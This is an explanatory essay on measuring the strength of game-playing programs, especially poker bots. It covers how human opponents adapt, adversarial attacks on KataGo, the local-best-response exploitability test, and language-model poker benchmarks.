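The usual standard error formula treats hands as independent draws from the same distribution. If a player is learning, their average result changes over time. The overall win rate then combines results from before and after they learned, so it may not predict how they would do in the next match.

A discovery also affects many hands at once. Suppose a team has an even chance of finding, halfway through, a weakness worth 100 mbb/g from then on. Finding it would improve their result for the whole match by 50 mbb/g, so the uncertainty about whether they find it has a standard deviation of 25. If luck in the cards gives a standard error of 40, the total is √(40² + 25²), or about 47. Doubling the number of hands would reduce the 40 but not the 25, because the team would still either find the weakness halfway through or not. Players who share notes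 also tend to make the same discovery at the same time, so four specialists who share notes don't provide four independent tests of whether people can adapt.

In a note to their paper on Libratus, Brown and Sandholm say that treating the hands as independent is "not entirely inappropriate" because both sides adapted. They presumably meant "not entirely appropriate". They say the confidence figures are only meant to give some intuition for the variance, and that 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands is a "massive and unambiguous victory" regardless. That seems fair, since learning would have to add far more uncertainty than it does in this example to put the result in doubt.

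Moravčík and colleagues point out that even the 80,000 hands of the Claudico match may not be enough to separate players who differ considerably in skill, whereas AIVAT, which reduces the effect of luck, can produce significant results in 3,000. Researchers who use AIVAT to shorten a match save time and money, but the program's opponents don't learn any faster, so they lose most of their opportunity to adapt. In a long match, AIVAT would make it much easier to see whether the opponents improved.

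### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In other games, people have found ways to beat programs that had already won high-profile matches. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. Five days later, OpenAI let the public play it. OpenAI had known that its earlier program for one-on-one games "would be exploitable through clever strategies" and wanted to find out how exploitable OpenAI Five was.

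The OpenAI Arena trial lasted four days. OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so every team faced the same opponent. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. The humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Even without those games, the humans won only 1.0%.

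Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human victories, and one of them won ten games in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes the streak to consistent "split-pushing", which means attacking different parts of the map separately instead of meeting the other team in a fight. Luck is a poor explanation, because even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

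Teams averaged 2.3 games each against OpenAI Five, so most barely had time to learn. GamesBeat reports that players spent an average of two and a half hours against the program, although one spent nearly 30. The overall win rate therefore mostly reflects how the program did against newcomers, and is a poor guide to how it would do against a team that had found the right plan and could keep using it.

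AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018 (DeepMind, 2019). The following year it played on the public European servers against people who had agreed that they might be matched with it. DeepMind disguised the program to keep the trial blind, according to Scientific American. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar finished rated above 99.8% of ranked players, though it couldn't beat the very best, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*.

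Disguising the program prevents people from playing differently just because their opponent is a computer. But it also makes it hard for them to share what they learn about the program or play it again to test an idea. The trial was therefore a good measure of how AlphaStar did against people who didn't know what they were facing, but not of how well those people could adapt.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that people, and in some cases other programs, found strategies that consistently beat leading programs for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft.

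People who look for a weakness may find one quickly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to exploit programs trained to play the fighting game Street Fighter. The programs could defend themselves to some extent, but human players could still beat them "rather consistently" with simple tactics, such as staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

### A computer-found weakness in Go

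In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and can capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Programs have beaten top professionals since 2016. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

The researchers found this strategy by training an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned to set up a small group of stones, lure KataGo into forming a ring around it, and then surround the ring from outside. KataGo misjudged the danger to the ring and eventually lost every stone in it.

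One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned to do the same without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on a public Go server, and won another while giving it a nine-stone head start. The expert also beat KataGo itself and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 steps of search per move. Even top professionals can't normally beat either program at that setting.

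KataGo's developer began adding examples of the pattern to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that this worked against the original attacker, which had won 97% of its games against an earlier version. They then trained new attackers against the improved versions of KataGo, and also tried a defence of their own, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns adapting to each other for nine rounds:

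| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the pattern, to December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More examples, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |

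KataGo plays at a superhuman level with only 64 steps of search. The attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with another type, a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too.

The new rings look much like the old ones to people, who find them no harder to defend against. A human expert could also reproduce the attacks on KataGo's official versions. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes the developer's training to fix particular blind spots as continuing through 2025.

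Finding an unfamiliar opponent's weakness can take much longer than learning to use it. Computers found the ring pattern six years after programs had overtaken the best humans, but a person who knows the pattern can use it in the next game.

In a more recent match, a person adapted without such a trick. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. He lost the first game badly. In the second, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, so that KataGo had less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that he also won the third, by 11.5 points.

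Three games are too few to show that the new plan made the difference, because a player facing an equal opponent would lose the first game and win the next two an eighth of the time. The conditions also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Unlike Libratus's opponents, he could also have practised against the program for as long as he liked, because anyone can download KataGo.

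### Why poker programs may be harder to beat

Brown and Sandholm attribute what happened in Dota 2 and StarCraft II to training methods that weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They count Dota 2 as a two-player game because teammates share a goal and can communicate freely. An exact equilibrium strategy would therefore have been unbeatable in the long run.

Pluribus and Libratus both used forms of counterfactual regret minimisation. In this method, a program plays against itself, then estimates how much better or worse the alternatives to each decision would have done. It adds each difference to a running total for that alternative, called its regret, and then chooses actions with higher regret more often. In the one-bet game, if the bettor bluffed too much, the regret for calling would rise and the caller would call more. Bluffing would then lose money, so the bettor would bluff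 less.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies played in this way approaches an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm say the method differs from those used for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II partly because it reviews untried alternatives.

Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play contributed to KataGo's weaknesses. A program that only plays a copy of itself may have little incentive to explore positions that both copies misjudge, so neither learns to exploit the mistake.

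The explanation is plausible, but people can still find weaknesses in a poker program by studying how it plays. Claudico's developers also aimed for an equilibrium, yet specialists found weaknesses because the program had solved a simplified game with too few bet sizes. Pluribus's method isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a six-player game.

Weaknesses are also harder to find in poker than in Go, and less rewarding to exploit. A poker player has to wait for suitable cards, often doesn't see what the program held, and wins only one pot when the exploit works, whereas a Go player can see the whole board, steer towards the same pattern in every game, and win the whole game with it. Failing to find a weakness in a few thousand hands is therefore much weaker evidence that none exists than failing to find one in a few thousand games of Go.

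### A match designed to measure adaptation

Even excellent results against a broad group of people don't show how those people would respond to a program over time. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) makes this point about a program for the board game Diplomacy. If the program did well, other players might copy its style, and their opponents might then learn to exploit that style.

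A poker match could measure adaptation directly. The organisers would freeze the program and recruit, say, eight specialists to play 30,000 hands each, in blocks of 5,000 with several days between them. After each block, a study group of four specialists, chosen at random at the start, would get complete records, including the cards the program folded, and could discuss them and use any software they liked. The other four would play without records or discussion. Both groups would get practice and get tired, so if the study group improved more, the likely cause would be its study of the program.

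Complete records would speed up learning considerably. In the earlier example, the players would see the program's cards every time the situation came up, so each member of a team of four would need 3,250 hands, less than one block.

AIVAT would make the results precise enough to be useful. If the standard deviation were 4.3 big blinds per hand, as in the DeepStack match, the change between the first and second halves of one group's 120,000 hands would have a 95% interval of about ±49 mbb/g. The equivalent interval for the Libratus match was ±157 mbb/g. The difference between the two groups' improvements would have an interval of about ±69 mbb/g, so the design could detect a large benefit from study but not a small one.

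Pay should reward players for discovering weaknesses. An idea that helped all four of Libratus's opponents equally earned them nothing extra, and Pluribus's opponents could often gain more by studying one another. The organisers could instead pay a flat fee for some blocks, so that players could test ideas without worrying about losses, and a team bonus for results in the others. To screen out most false alarms, they could also pay for each written description of a weakness only if it helps a specialist who has never faced the program win more from it in new hands.

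The organisers could also plant a known flaw in a second copy of the program, such as bluffing with half rather than a third of its bets in one situation, without telling the players which copy they were facing. This would show how long specialists take to notice a weakness of a given size. If they played 30,000 hands each without finding a planted flaw worth 50 mbb/g, their failure to find a flaw in the original program would be weak evidence that it had none.

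## Can computer opponents replace human ones?

Testing a poker program against people is slow and expensive. The Libratus match took 20 days, and its four specialists were paid $200,000. In 2026, Provost and colleagues used another program as the opponent, so testing 14 language models cost about $5,200 in total.

Researchers use computer opponents to test a poker program in two ways. They can write an attacker that searches the program's strategy for weaknesses, or they can run an ordinary match against a strong reference program.

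### Calculating the worst case

Heads-up limit hold'em has fewer than 10^14 decision points, few enough for a computer to calculate the best response to any strategy. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly how much a limit program could lose. Much of the progress in limit hold'em came from being able to measure this, according to Lisý and Bowling's *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). In 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved the game, with a strategy that fills 11 terabytes and took more than 900 years of processor time to compute.

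For a program like Cepheus, calculating a best response can replace human opponents in testing whether anyone could beat it by a meaningful amount. A best response wins at least as much as any person could, including one who had studied the program for years. The calculation doesn't show how much the program would win from people.

HUNL is far too large for this calculation, so Lisý and Bowling proposed a cheap approximation called local best response (LBR). LBR can't see the program's cards, but it can look up how likely the program is to take each action with every possible hand. It plays a hand as follows:

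1. At the start, it treats every pair of cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would take that action with it. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.
3. On its own turn, it calculates how often its cards would win if the remaining public cards came out and nobody bet again.
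4. It uses that figure to estimate the value of folding, calling and each bet it is allowed to make, then picks the best.

If the pot is P, the cost of calling is c and the chance of winning is w, the estimated values are:

fold = 0

call = wP − (1 − w)c

raise by b = fP + (1 − f)(w′(P + b) − (1 − w′)(c + b))

Here f is the chance that the program folds to the raise, and w′ is the chance of beating the hands it wouldn't fold. If nobody has bet yet, c is zero and the last formula gives the value of a bet.

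In the one-bet game, suppose the program bluffs with every worthless hand. When the program bets, LBR calculates that half of the program's possible hands are bluffs. The pot is now two chips and a call costs one, so calling is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = half a chip, and LBR always calls. If the program bluffs with only half its worthless hands, a third of its bets are bluffs, and calling is worth ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0.

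LBR can also find good bluffs. If the pot is ten big blinds and the program folds 60% of the time to a bet of ten, betting a hand that can't win at showdown earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 big blinds on average.

The researchers play many hands this way and record LBR's average winnings. LBR follows the rules of poker, so on average it can't win more than the true best response. Its win rate is therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

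### What LBR found

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: Slumbot and Act1 from 2016, and the 2013 and 2014 versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean. All four had solved a smaller game that treated similar hands alike. Moravčík and colleagues later ran the same test on DeepStack. These are LBR's win rates in mbb/g, with the 2013 Hyperborean left out:

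| Bets that LBR could make | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (only fold, check or call) | 721 | 522 | 407 | −428 |
| The pot or all-in, in the last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −383 |
| 56 sizes, in the last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | −775 |
| 56 sizes, in every round | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | Not listed |

With its best settings, LBR won more than 3,000 mbb/g from each of the competition programs, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. It lost more than 350 mbb/g to DeepStack with every setting listed.

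Most of the losses came from pot-sized and all-in bets. The competition programs' strategies almost always included these sizes, so the programs did not have to round them. Lisý and Bowling conclude that grouping similar hands together was a larger problem than rounding bets.

People would find it much harder to win this much. LBR is given the program's exact probabilities, while a person has to estimate them from the few hands in which the program shows its cards. Claudico also grouped hands and rounded bets, and four specialists beat it by 92 mbb/g over 80,000 hands. Nobody reported an LBR result for Claudico, but if it was as exploitable as these four programs, the specialists won about 3% of what they could have.

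### Why DeepStack could still have weaknesses

LBR plans only one action ahead, which can be a serious handicap even against a terrible player. Suppose the opponent calls every bet, and both players have 200 big blinds. The best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then go all-in with the better half of hands. These win three-quarters of the time, for an average profit of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34, because it went all-in as soon as it was a slight favourite. When the researchers made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49.

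LBR also won more from the competition programs when it waited to bet. It won 763 mbb/g from Slumbot when it could use 56 bet sizes in every round, but 3,763 mbb/g when it could use them only in the last two rounds. When LBR bet early, the programs often folded before they had put much money into the pot.

The settings can change which program looks worse. With pot-sized and all-in bets, LBR won 1,423 mbb/g more from Slumbot than from Act1, but with 56 bet sizes in every round, it won 1,666 mbb/g more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

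In a test directly relevant to DeepStack, Lisý and Bowling built a program that distinguished every hand but used only two bet sizes, the pot and all-in. When LBR was limited to those sizes, it lost 536 mbb/g, much as it had against DeepStack. But with so few bet sizes, the researchers could also calculate the true best response, which won 90 mbb/g, so LBR's result was 626 mbb/g too low.

If LBR fell equally short against DeepStack, DeepStack's exploitability would be about 240 mbb/g, even though LBR lost to it by 383 mbb/g. That is almost five times what a professional hopes to win from an opponent, but the figure is only an illustration, since the shortfall varies from program to program and this one played with half the chips.

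The same program lost 2,403 mbb/g once LBR could use 56 bet sizes, because it had to round most of them. DeepStack had no trouble with unfamiliar bets. It passed a test that exposed huge flaws in other leading programs, which is good evidence that it didn't share them. Moravčík and colleagues say only that finding its weaknesses would take a more sophisticated search.

Lisý and Bowling note that LBR could look further ahead, though this would take more computation. An attacker could also learn from experience, as the programs that beat KataGo at Go did. Either method would still give only a lower bound, but it would be more reassuring if a stronger attacker failed.

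### Matches against a reference program

An ordinary match between programs needs no access to either one's strategy, and the developers can repeat it whenever they change something. Brown and Sandholm used Baby Tartanian8, their winner of the 2016 competition, to test several versions of Libratus. These are their win rates, with 95% intervals:

| Version of Libratus | Win rate against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/g) |
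|---|---|
| Precomputed strategy only | −8 ± 15 |
| Precomputed strategy without its least likely actions | 18 ± 21 |
| New strategies during play, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| New strategies during play, as used against the specialists | 63 ± 28 |

Calculating new strategies during the hand improved the result by about 71 mbb/g, with an interval of about ±32. Measuring this improvement against people would have taken another match as long as the first, and the specialists would have had more experience by then.

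A margin of 63 mbb/g was large for a match between programs. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by only 12 and 24 mbb/g.

A change that helps against a reference program can hurt against people. Removing the least likely actions seemed to improve Libratus's result by 26 mbb/g, though the interval is also about ±26. Brown and Sandholm say this tends to help against programs that don't adapt, but makes a strategy easier to predict and therefore easier to exploit. They didn't use it in the last two betting rounds when Libratus played the specialists.

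In work on smaller versions of poker, too, a developer who looked only at matches between programs could have chosen the wrong method. Libratus used a safer method to recalculate its strategy. Earlier versions of that method did substantially worse than unsafe methods in matches between programs, so developers didn't use them. But in one small game, an unsafe method raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/g, while Brown and Sandholm's safe method cut it to 10.

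### Predicting results against people

Libratus won 63 mbb/g from Baby Tartanian8 and 147 mbb/g from the four specialists. This doesn't show that Baby Tartanian8 was better than the specialists by 84 mbb/g, even though the difference has an interval of about ±80 and so is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

Libratus's developers based many of its bet sizes on the play of earlier competition programs. Baby Tartanian8 was one of the leading competition programs, so it probably had prepared answers to many of Libratus's bets, while the specialists had little practice against its more unusual ones. Baby Tartanian8 also couldn't get tired or discouraged. In a direct match, the specialists could have looked for its weaknesses, as they did with Claudico. Lisý and Bowling, who didn't get to test Baby Tartanian8, expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its strategy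 to fit the competition's disk space limit.

A match with a reference program is more useful for catching gross errors. A program that loses heavily to an opponent that isn't trying to exploit it must be making outright mistakes, and some of these would cost it money against good players too. A narrow win or loss is much weaker evidence of how the program would do against those players.

The dispute over DeepStack's lack of published wins against earlier programs was partly about which test to trust. Each team preferred a test that its own program had passed. DeepStack's developers relied on LBR, while Brown and Sandholm, who developed Libratus, reported match results for full HUNL and calculated exploitability only in smaller games. DeepStack and Libratus never played each other. Sandholm and Brown said that more matches for Libratus would be expensive and pointless because it had already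 beaten the best earlier program and top specialists.

Zarick and colleagues later tested their rebuilt DeepStack against both LBR and Slumbot. LBR, limited to folding and calling, lost to the rebuilt program by 536 mbb/g, slightly more than it had lost to the original. LBR could win 4,020 mbb/g from Slumbot, yet the rebuilt DeepStack failed to beat Slumbot. If it had been better than Slumbot in every respect, it should have won easily.

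The two results are compatible because Slumbot's flaws lead to large losses only against an opponent that targets them. The rebuilt DeepStack played its own approximate equilibrium and didn't look for flaws. Zarick and colleagues' improved program, Supremus, did well on both tests. It beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g, with a standard error of 44, and LBR did worse against it than against DeepStack.

### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

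The standard opponent for testing language models is now GTO Wizard AI, which learned by playing against itself and calculates its strategy during play. It beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands in 2022. Provost and colleagues say this result makes it the strongest no-limit hold'em program, but Supremus had beaten Slumbot by almost the same margin two years earlier.

In the benchmark published in March 2026, each model played 5,000 hands. It received a written description of the hand so far and had no calculator or other tools. These are some of the results, adjusted for luck with AIVAT, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's detailed figures:

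| Player | Win rate (mbb/g) | Cost of 5,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 ± 60 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 ± 73 | $1,915 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | $323 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −223 ± 101 | $142 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 | $72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 ± 124 | $59 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 | $612 |
| Always folds | −646 ± 34 | |
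| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 | $403 |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be luck, but GPT-5.3 was clearly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In under three years, OpenAI's models went from losing about twice as much as a player who always folds to losing a quarter as much. Newer models may well do better.

Some of the errors were basic. GPT-5.3 misread whether its two cards shared a suit in about 2% of hands, which affected its play for the rest of the hand. GPT-4 once mistook three fives among the public cards for five of a kind. Provost and colleagues think such misreadings explain only part of the gap to GTO Wizard AI.

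The models also play predictably. As the big blind facing a raise, GPT-5.3 reraised with only its very best hands and called with almost everything else. A person who noticed could fold to the reraise unless they had an excellent hand, but GTO Wizard AI wins nothing extra from this habit.

The scores are therefore also a kind of lower bound. GPT-5.3 lost 160 mbb/g to an opponent that did not adapt to its play, and a best response would win at least that much, possibly far more. Slumbot, for example, lost 194 mbb/g to GTO Wizard AI but 4,020 mbb/g to LBR.

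Running LBR on a language model would be expensive because LBR requires data on how the model would play each of its 1,326 possible hands. GPT-5.3 cost about 21 cents per hand in the benchmark, so querying it once for each possibility would cost roughly $280 for every hand LBR played. The researchers would have to query it repeatedly to estimate probabilities, which would raise the cost further.

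### Is PokerSkill "expert-level"?

The best published scores by language models against GTO Wizard AI come from *PokerSkill*, in which Li and colleagues gave models written poker rules. The paper's title says language models can play "expert-level" poker this way.

A rule-based program first sorts the model's hand into one of 23 classes and checks the betting for about 60 patterns. From these it calculates an "attack budget" and a "defence budget", which are roughly how many bets the hand justifies making or calling. Each bet uses up part of a budget, and larger bets use up more. The program then gives the model relevant advice and a short list of reasonable actions, from which the model picks one.

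Sometimes the list leaves the model little to decide. In one example, GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs. Its action before the flop came from a table. On the flop, the only option listed was to bet a quarter of the pot, and on the turn it was to check. On the river, GPT-5.5 could check, make a small bet or bluff with a large one, and it bet 21 big blinds into a pot of 28.

Li and colleagues tested three models in April and May 2026, over at least 5,000 hands each. GTO Wizard AI was the only opponent. The intervals here treat the paper's margins as single standard errors, as the note to its main results does, although an appendix describes them as 95% intervals:

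| Player | Without the rules (mbb/g) | With the rules (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 49 | −57 ± 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | −80 ± 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 55 | −87 ± 125 |
| No model (always takes the first listed action) | | −132 ± 37 |

The rules clearly helped GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, but the result for Opus 4.7 is too uncertain to tell. The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 without them. With the rules, GPT-5.5 did about 75 mbb/g better than the rules alone, which is more than luck would explain. Neither Claude model was clearly better than the rules alone.

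GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per hand and the Claude models about 7 cents, for a total of more than $2,500. The method involves no training and doesn't calculate an equilibrium during play, but experienced players among the authors wrote the rules, drawing on their years of studying equilibrium strategies.

No human expert played in the study, so the "expert-level" claim is based largely on a comparison with Slumbot. All three models with the rules lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did (194 mbb/g), but so did GPT-5.3 without the rules. Slumbot played in 2022, and GTO Wizard AI may have changed since. Losing less to a common opponent also doesn't show that a model would beat Slumbot, let alone a person.

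GPT-5.5 with the rules lost 57 mbb/g to GTO Wizard AI, less than the 147 that four specialists lost to Libratus or the 165 that Dong Kim lost to ReBeL. It may be that good at avoiding outright mistakes, but the losses aren't directly comparable because the specialists faced different programs, and GTO Wizard AI may be easier or harder for a person to play against. Professionals' usual target of 50 mbb/g isn't a useful comparison either, because it refers to what they win from other people.

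### Putting the scores on a human scale

The simplest way to find out what these scores mean would be to have specialists play GTO Wizard AI under the same rules. At the pace of the DeepStack study, 5,000 hands would take one person about 62 hours at a single table. If AIVAT worked as well for people as it did for the best language models, the combined result of four specialists would have a 95% interval of about ±40 mbb/g. Researchers could then compare a language model's score with that of a known group of people.

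The specialists' result would still measure mainly how well they avoided mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI wouldn't adjust its play to exploit them. They would have to play a language model to show whether they could exploit it. GTO Wizard AI would play the model the same way after 30,000 hands as in the first, and LBR would have the model's whole strategy before the match began. People would start without that knowledge and improve as they played, and matches against either kind of computer opponent can't measure how quickly.
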